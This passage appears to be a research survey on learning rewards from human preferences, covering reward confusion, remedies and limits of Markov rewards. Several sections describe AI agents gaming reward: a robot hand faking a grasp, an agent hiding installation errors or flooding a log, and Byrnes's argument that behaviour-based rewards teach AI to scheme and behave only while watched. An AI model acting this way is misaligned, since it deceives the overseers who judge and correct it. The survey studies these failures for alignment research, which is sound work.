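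Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved reaching. It didn't help with feeding, because the reward should depend on the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Removing too much also does harm. When the reward model had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the hidden reward without that information still succeeded 99% of the time, so the reward model needed information about the food even though the robot could do the task without it.

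Tien and colleagues also tried judges with faults like those in B-Pref. When judges erred on close pairs, or skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor, the reward models were at least as accurate as with a perfect judge, but the policies were far worse. One group of reward models predicted 99.5% of held-out choices but led to worse behaviour than models trained on less data, which predicted 98.5%.

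A correct reward doesn't rule out this kind of confusion either. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right during training. Agents trained on the true reward can learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

### A judge who can't see enough

In Tien and colleagues' main experiments, the judge knew exactly what had happened, but OpenAI's simulated hand fooled its human judges by only seeming to grasp an object. A reward model trained on their answers could predict their choices perfectly and still reward the fake grasp. Asking more questions of the same kind would make this worse, because people would approve of each new clip too. The added depth cues helped because they changed what people could see.

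Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse judges who choose by the return they expect, given what they believe happened. Ordinary reward learning from these judges produces a reward for looking good. Suppose the same events always look the same to the judges, and no policy both looks best and is best. Lang and colleagues proved that the policy that looks best must then make judges overrate it more than they would overrate the truly best policy, sacrifice real return so that judges underrate it less, or do both.

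In two examples, an agent installs software while a person reads only the log. In the first, the agent can hide the error messages from a failed installation, which gets it a higher reward if the person assumes that a log without errors means the agent never tried. In the second, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a suspicious person assumes that nothing was installed. The agent then prints a long log that the person would rather not read.

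### Modelling what the judge believed

If a program knew what the person believed, it could credit the answer to the believed behaviour instead of the actual one. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop this idea. They assume that people think in terms of features, such as "the ball was grasped", and that each feature i has a fixed worth wᵢ to the person. If fᵢ is how far the feature was really present and bᵢ is how far the person believed it was, then

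true worth = Σ fᵢ wᵢ,  judged worth = Σ bᵢ wᵢ.

The program observes the judged worth, models the beliefs b, solves for w, and uses w to score what really happened.

Suppose a hand either grasps a ball or hovers in front of it, and the person values a grasp at 1 and hovering at 0. From the front, a hovering hand looks like a grasp, and the person is 90% sure that it is one. The clip therefore gets a score of 0.9, and an ordinary reward model learns that hovering is worth 0.9. A program that knows the person's belief writes

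0.9 = 0.9 w(grasp) + 0.1 w(hover).

This equation isn't enough to determine both values, because it holds if a grasp is worth 1 and hovering 0, but also if a grasp is worth 0 and hovering 9. A second clip, filmed from the side, clearly shows the hand hovering, and the person gives it 0. So w(hover) = 0, and the first equation gives w(grasp) = 1. The program can now mark down hovering even in clips that fool the person.

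Comparisons would show only the difference between the two scores, 0.9, which gives w(grasp) − w(hover) = 1. That is enough to rank the behaviours correctly because the beliefs about each clip add up to the same total.

The method recovers the person's true preferences under three conditions:

- **The worth of behaviour is a weighted sum of features.** A person who values a grasp only if the ball is red needs "grasped a red ball" as a separate feature.
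- **The belief model is right, or general enough.** The program's features don't have to match the person's. But its model must be able to represent every combination of true worth and judged worth that the person's real values and beliefs could produce.
- **The clips reveal enough.** The beliefs they produce must vary enough to separate all the features that can occur together. In particular, people must notice every kind of fault at least sometimes. If nobody ever saw the hand from the side, no number of answers would settle what hovering is worth.

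Extra assumptions can make up for a judge's limited view. Lang and Forré give the example of a hand that presses a button on a 2×2 grid. The judge watches from below and can't tell the upper row from the lower, so a reward of +1 for pressing in one position and −1 for pressing in its mirror image would cancel out in every judgement. If we assume that mirrored and rotated scenes are equally good, and that only pressing can earn a reward, the judgements determine the reward exactly.

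Lang and colleagues proved that if the answers would determine the return when the beliefs are known exactly, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. If the person in the example is 80% sure, the clip scores 0.8, and a program that assumes 90% infers that a grasp is worth 0.89 instead of 1.

Lang and colleagues also tested the idea on the software examples, using a simulated person whose beliefs they gave to the program. Ordinary learning failed to find the best policy in all four cases, while accounting for the beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, the person's answers didn't fully determine the reward, and the researchers attribute the success to luck.

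Nobody can write down a real person's beliefs about a long log like this, so Lang and Forré propose using a large pretrained model. Its internal activations as it reads the full record would serve as the features of what happened. The same model, given only what the person saw and prompted to think "like a typical human evaluator", would supply the beliefs. They haven't tested this, and they acknowledge that a model may imitate people's answers even if its internal activations don't reflect their blind spots.

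### Which remedies work?

Collecting new feedback throughout training has the best record in games. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the reward model only when it was frozen, although performance sometimes dipped temporarily even with new feedback. In a preliminary test, however, Tien and colleagues added comparisons of ten runs by the latest policy in each of 50 rounds. The reward model remained accurate, but the policy still performed poorly. McKinney and colleagues also collected feedback throughout training, and their reward model worked for the agent in the clips but not for the next agent, so new feedback can correct the current agent's mistakes without making the reward reliable elsewhere.

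More varied data addresses the cause that McKinney and colleagues suspected. Tien and colleagues used the same simulated runner, with recordings that ranged from random to expert. With 7,140 comparisons, the learned reward scored expert running about the same as the policy trained on that reward. With 52,326, it scored expert running much higher than the policy. But such variety doesn't cover everything an agent may try, since random actions rarely move a spoon behind someone's head. Recent robot reward models provide more evidence that varied data helps. Recordings of failures improved Robometer's rankings, and examples of bad behaviour brought other models' scores closer to people's.

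Giving the reward model better inputs can help when more data doesn't. In the scratching task, a scratch counts only if the tool moves far enough from its last point of contact without pressing too hard. The reward model received all of these measurements but didn't learn to combine them. Adding a single input that indicated a successful scratch sharply improved performance. This fix requires someone to know which concept is missing. Large pretrained models already contain many such concepts, but RRM-Bench-1K shows that reward models built on them can still fail to detect when a task goes wrong.

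Averaging several reward models can remove some accidental high scores. Suppose five networks score an outside cell at 14, 2, −3, 5 and 1, and every inside cell is worth 10. An agent trained on the first network alone will go outside, but one trained on the average will stay inside, because the outside cell's average score is only 3.8. In McKinney and colleagues' divided grid, every new agent trained on an average of five models did at least as well as the first agent. Averaging won't help if all the models have learned the same wrong thing from the same recordings.

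Tien and colleagues also tried penalising unfamiliar behaviour, much like the drift penalty for language models, but this made matters worse. Exact probabilities weren't available for the robot, so a second network had to estimate which behaviour was unfamiliar, and the agent exploited that network's errors too.

Retraining worked better in a more recent test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a flawed reward, then trains new policies on the repaired version. These policies did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, though, the policy got worse when it trained for many more steps than the repair had taken, so the paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as the repair.

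General reward models for robots face this test every time someone uses them, because their training ends before the new robot starts to practise. Robometer passed it on a real arm, though the policy was already partly competent.

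## Asking for preferences in more abstract terms

A reward model can learn the wrong cue partly because a choice between two clips comes without a reason. Suppose a host prefers a clip in which the robot lowers a glass slowly onto the tray to one in which it lets go early and chips the glass. The choice could express:

- a liking for that slow movement, with that glass and that tray
- a liking for the outcome, a glass without chips
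- a liking for careful handling of anything
- a rule, such as "never let go of an object in mid-air".

All four predict the same answer, but their predictions differ for a plastic cup that can't chip. A robot that cares only about the outcome has no reason to lower that cup slowly, while one that likes careful handling does.

*Human values and cyclical preferences*, a set of rough working notes, describes two ways to go wrong when inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. The inferred preference can be too concrete, such as wanting to raise their left arm by two centimetres on a particular day in a particular place. It can also be too general, such as caring only about maximising money. The notes suggest using known mistakes in human reasoning to detect preferences that are too concrete. For example, people often give about as much to save a few birds as to save many. This is a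 mistake if they want to save as many birds as possible, but not if they want the most pleasure from saving birds at the least cost. A program that finds no mistakes in people's behaviour has therefore probably inferred preferences that are too concrete. The notes report no experiment, and someone still has to decide which choices are mistakes.

### Asking which features mattered

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), people choose between two mushrooms, then say which has the better colour, size and so on. They also describe which features decided the choice. The reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of rewards for single features, so the Bradley–Terry loss can apply to each feature as well as to the whole mushroom:

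loss = (1 − β) × loss for whole examples + β × loss for features.

A β of 0.5 worked best.

The program treats any feature the person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice. It then creates new pairs by swapping the irrelevant features and keeping the person's answer. This could help with the earlier example of a gripper that approached a glass slowly while a lamp happened to be on. If slowness and the lamp have weights w(slow) and w(lamp), preferring that clip to a fast one with the lamp off implies only that

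w(slow) + w(lamp) > 0,

which is true even if the lamp gets all the credit. If the person says "because it was slow", the program adds a pair in which the slow clip has the lamp off and the fast one has it on. The same answer now implies that

w(slow) − w(lamp) > 0.

For any weight on slowness, the loss over both pairs is lowest when the lamp's weight is zero. If there are six features and the person mentions one, a single answer can produce up to 31 extra pairs.

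In tests with simulated answers, the full method needed the fewest comparisons to learn an accurate reward, and its advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. Peng and colleagues show the reduction in learning curves and don't give a single number for it. The method also did better than plain comparisons on a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 turned people's real descriptions into lists of relevant features.

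Thirty-six people then answered 30 questions each about mushrooms, 12 for each type of question, and the results followed the same pattern. But the researchers had given them the scoring rules to apply. The study shows that people can report which features matter when they already know, which is easier than working out why they like something.

People who compared features without describing them took longer and found the task harder than people who made plain comparisons. Those who also wrote descriptions did not take significantly longer or find the task significantly harder than the plain-comparison group. This is surprising because they had the most to do, but it may be due to chance, since each group had only 12 people.

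Some preferences don't divide into features. Someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size. Swapping features is easy in a data table about mushrooms but hard in a video, where turning off a lamp also changes the shadows.

### Guessing the preference behind a change in behaviour

A language model can sometimes guess what a person left unsaid. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, apply this to demonstrations:

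1. The program looks for two demonstrations of the same instruction that differ in a way the instruction doesn't explain. For example, a person might steer a robot straight to a bin when there is a shirt on the floor, but go around a drill.
2. GPT-4 reads descriptions of both scenes and proposes hidden preferences, each with a probability P(θ | s, s′, ℓ, Δ = 1). Here θ is a possible preference, s and s′ are the scenes, ℓ is the instruction, and Δ = 1 means that the behaviour changed without explanation.
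3. The program measures GPT-4's uncertainty by the entropy, −Σ P log P. If this is below 1, it accepts the likeliest preference. Otherwise it asks the person.
4. GPT-4 decides which objects matter given that preference. The program hides everything else from the robot's policy, which then learns by imitation.

With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.64, so the program would accept the first guess. Four equally likely guesses have an entropy of 1.39, so it would ask.

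In nine simulated scenarios with 20 demonstrations each, the method tended to do better than imitation without a guessed preference, but the difference was significant in only four. When 12 people had personal preferences, such as a favourite food, asking them worked better than guessing. They also found describing a preference less effort than picking the relevant features from a list.

A real Spot robot, a four-legged machine with an arm, learned from the demonstrations with the drill and the shirt. It then avoided a laptop, which it had never seen anyone avoid. This is a good example of learning something broader than a movement, but it doesn't show exactly what the robot learned. "Avoid electronics", "avoid hard objects" and "avoid expensive objects" all fit the drill, the shirt and the laptop. Testing the robot with a brick, which is hard but neither electronic nor expensive, would help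 to separate these rules.

### Giving a reason with each choice

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons of simulated off-road drives. For each one, a person chose a clip and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The reward model also learned to predict the reasons:

loss = preference loss + 0.2 × reason loss + 0.001 × regularisation.

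The regularisation term penalised large rewards and sudden changes in reward between steps. The agent then trained on the ordinary task reward plus λ times the learned reward. Three evaluators compared the resulting drives without knowing which method produced each one.

| What the reward model trained on | Success, λ = 0.1 | Evaluators' preference, λ = 0.1 | Success, λ = 0.2 | Evaluators' preference, λ = 0.2 |
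|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices and regularisation | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Reasons helped a great deal when they were the only addition. But evaluators liked the results of regularisation alone about as much as those of regularisation with reasons, and regularisation needs no extra answers. Every version used the same 350 comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasons reduce the number needed.

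The weak effect may be due to how the reasons enter the model. Ticking "safe clearance" trains the network to recognise clearance, but the reward is a separate output that doesn't have to depend on clearance.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, make the reward depend on the reason more directly. In their example, a person always sees a large red box and a small blue one, and prefers the clip in which the robot picks up the large red one. A reward model could learn to favour red. Their method represents each clip as a list of numbers, φ. A language model turns the stated reason ("because it picks up the large box") into a direction ψ, and the task into a direction θ. The reward is φ · θ, and the program splits φ into a part along the reason and a remainder:

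φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ,  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

Each part contributes its own reward, r∥ = φ∥ · θ and r⊥ = φ⊥ · θ. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only r∥, and one version of the method adds a weighted penalty of (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))². Suppose the preferred clip has r∥ = 2 and r⊥ = 3, and the other clip has 0 for both. An ordinary reward model's loss would use the total gap of 5. This method's loss uses only the gap of 2, and in the version with the penalty, 9 times the weight is added to the loss, which pushes the two r⊥ values together.

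The learned rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of other methods when conditions changed, and policies trained on them did up to twice as well on new tasks. However, the network that produces φ is also learned, so it could still put redness along the direction for "large" if every large box is red and no other comparisons separate the two.

A reason can also change how strongly a choice counts. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, had people compare clips of a simulated racing car. A preference for an ordinary reason might be labelled 0.75, and a preference because the other clip was unsafe might be labelled 1. The loss for a pair is lowest when the predicted probability equals the label, so training with a label of 0.75 pushes the gap in partial return towards log 3, or about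 1.1, while training with a label of 1 makes the gap as wide as possible. Using safety reasons significantly improved safety, though it could reduce performance or other aspects of safety.

Explanations can also help people answer. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), 12 people answered preference questions with and without explanations that focused their attention. After ten questions, the results were significantly better with explanations. However, the narrow focus conflicted with some people's wish to balance several aims. Answering also took far less physical effort than correcting a robot by moving its arm (average physical demand ratings of 3.8 and 31.7), though the ratings came from separate groups.

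### Turning words and switches into trajectories

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of feedback as a choice among options, including options the person was not shown. The program lists the options, assigns each one a trajectory or a set of trajectories, and computes which reward functions would make the person's choice likely.

| What the person does | What else the person could have done | What the program assigns to the action |
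|---|---|---|
| Chooses clip A | Choose clip B | The trajectory in clip A |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Push it in another way | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Presses the off switch | Leave the robot running | The path so far, then standing still |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Give another instruction | Every path that avoids the rug |
| Criticises the robot | Praise it | The path the person had expected |

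If R(c) is the average return of the trajectories assigned to option c, the probability of choosing it is

P(c) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options and β measures how reliably the person chooses. With two clips and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose the host switches off the robot just as it is about to rush past some glasses. A reward function that penalises breakage scores the planned path at −5, and one that counts only speed scores it at 2. Both score standing still at 0. With β = 1, the host would press the switch with probability 0.99 under the breakage reward and 0.12 under the speed reward. If both rewards were equally likely beforehand, the breakage reward is 89% likely after the switch-off.

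The calculation is easy, but choosing the options and trajectories is hard. If the host pressed the switch because the phone rang, or expected the robot to turn towards the guests and not the glasses, the program would compare the wrong things. Jeon and colleagues warn that a mistake about the unseen options can lead to a worse reward. They also note that when people can give feedback in several ways, their choice of method is informative too. For example, someone who presses the off switch has chosen not to gently correct the robot's arm.

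Abstract language is even harder to translate. A program can check whether a path crosses a rug, but to translate "handle the glasses carefully" it would need to know which trajectories are careful, which is what the host was trying to teach it. The other instructions a person could have given matter here too. A robot that never moves obeys "do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay still would have said "stay there".

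Where the translation works, the program can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, assuming that each depends only on the reward. In tests by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first, and comparisons became more useful later for fine adjustments.

### Rules that no step-by-step reward can express

Even if a program understands a rule perfectly, its reward function may be unable to express it. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three kinds of task:

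- **A set of acceptable policies.** Any policy in the set is fine, and all others are worse.
- **An ordering of policies.** Some policies are better than others, and some pairs may have no ranking.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** For example, reaching the goal safely within 30 steps might be best, and reaching a halfway point within 20 might be second best.

They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. A Markov reward depends only on the current step (the situation, the action and perhaps the next situation). One of their examples is "always move in the same direction", where any direction will do.

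In a smaller version, a robot passes two guests. The host doesn't mind which side it passes on, as long as it uses the same side for both. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for passing the first guest on the left and right, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards for the second. The robot's situation includes which guest it is passing but not which side it used before.

| | Second guest on the left | Second guest on the right |
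|---|---|---|
| **First guest on the left** | L₁ + L₂ (acceptable) | L₁ + R₂ |
| **First guest on the right** | R₁ + L₂ | R₁ + R₂ (acceptable) |

The two acceptable totals add up to L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂, and so do the other two. No choice of rewards can therefore make both acceptable totals higher than the other two.

More comparisons wouldn't help. Even if the host compares each acceptable walk with each unacceptable one and always chooses correctly, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when left and right get the same reward. Pooling the answers of two judges with opposite wishes had the same result, but here the answers all come from one person and are perfectly consistent.

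The remedy is to include the missing information in the description of the situation. If the robot remembers which side it used first, it can earn a reward for using that side again. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also notes that a simple change to how situations are described can resolve such a counterexample. The Preference Transformer similarly lets rewards depend on earlier steps. But a reward that depends on the whole history is much harder to learn, because the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length.

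*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) also points out that no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only best policy. If all three moves are equally good, always playing rock is just as good as mixing them.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* reports how often such tasks arise in small random environments, most of them with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets of acceptable policies had no suitable reward, and the share without one rose as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The sets were random, so this doesn't show how often the rules people care about lack a suitable reward. For any task of these three kinds in a finite environment, the researchers' algorithms can efficiently find a suitable reward or determine that there is none.

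### Urges, goals and values

People may also want conflicting things at once. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and values. At midnight, a host may want to leave the dishes, aim to have the table clear by breakfast, see themselves as a considerate neighbour, and value peace and quiet. A robot that starts the dishwasher serves the practical goal but may wake the people next door.

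These layers differ from levels of abstractness, since a short-term want can be broad, such as wanting no noise at all, and a value can settle a single case. But they raise a similar question, because a program that learns from quick choices may give the most weight to what the person wants at that moment.

Asking more abstract questions doesn't avoid the problem, because the wording can affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably when given its survival rate than when given the equivalent death rate. A host might similarly answer "yes" to "careful handling" and "no" to "slow service", even if both describe the same robot.

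Kanwal and Tran propose a limit on how much conflict an AI system may cause between the layers:

Σ γᵗ D(t) ≤ ε.

D(t) measures how strongly the layers disagree about what to do at time t, γ can reduce the weight of later conflict, and ε is the most conflict allowed. A further aim is that the person approves of the result later, when their preferences may have changed. This is an untested sketch of a theory, and using it would still require measuring the layers and choosing ε.

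Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that alignment work often treats preferences as concrete forms of values, and that philosophers increasingly question this. The midnight example supports their doubts, because a choice to run the dishwasher reveals a goal but not whether the host values convenience more than quiet.

### The same behaviour from different motives

Byrnes (2025), in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that a reward based on visible behaviour cannot capture some differences, such as the one between lying and getting caught lying. Suppose people penalise a robot for every broken glass they see, but the robot sometimes hides the pieces under a napkin. Training then consistently rewards "break no glasses that anyone will find", and only inconsistently rewards "break no glasses". Byrnes expects powerful AI systems to learn the motive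 that fits the reward better, and eventually to cooperate only while they might be caught.

The argument mainly concerns a hypothetical future AI that learns similarly to the human brain. Byrnes extends it to language models only if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. He doesn't think more labels would solve the problem, because an AI that can fool people can also fool a model trained on their judgements. He also doesn't think that catching an AI in staged tests would change its goals. Similarly, a prisoner punished for failed escapes may still leave if the guards are gone and the door is open.

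One commenter replied that AI assistants that monitor the system can be imperfect as long as the system can't systematically exploit them. Byrnes revised part of the post in response, but still holds that imperfect monitoring would teach the AI to want to avoid detection. Another commenter asked whether a reward based on an AI's internal workings would have the same fault, since the AI might learn to fake the internal signs of honesty. Byrnes partly agreed. He had offered such rewards as a possible alternative because he thinks human social instincts work similarly.

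The argument is right that there is a limit to what an AI can learn from clips, but it doesn't establish which motive the AI will learn. Two motives that earn the same reward in training explain that reward equally well, and Byrnes's case for the worse motive depends on the AI regularly misbehaving without being penalized.

Motives also differ from preferences about how something happens. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of wanting humans to remain in control. An AI that took control and later gave it back could produce the same final state as one that never took it. Similarly, a robot might take a plate from a guest who is still eating and return it a minute later. A judge would need to see the whole trajectory, not just the final table, to object.

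### Vague words and concrete cases

Hwang and colleagues point out that language can convey much more than a choice between two clips, but that it is often vague. Nearly every host would agree that a robot should be careful, even if they disagreed about how fast it may carry a glass. A judgement of a clip is narrower, but someone else can check the judgement by watching the same clip.

The people who compared written recovery plans for computer agents agreed only slightly more often than chance, even though each question was about a specific situation. But disagreement about a specific plan is at least visible, whereas two people can both approve of "respect users' choices" and never discover that they mean different things by it.

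A designer can ask for a rule and then test it on particular cases. Suppose a host tells a robot that clears plates, "Never take a plate from someone who is still eating." The program could show the host one guest who has put down their fork with food left on the plate, and another who is chewing but holds the plate out to the robot. If the host wants the robot to take the second plate, the rule has an exception that the host forgot to mention. A rule that depends on six yes-or-no conditions has 64 possible cases, which is too many for most hosts to review, so the program should start with cases where the stated rule and a plausible alternative give different answers.
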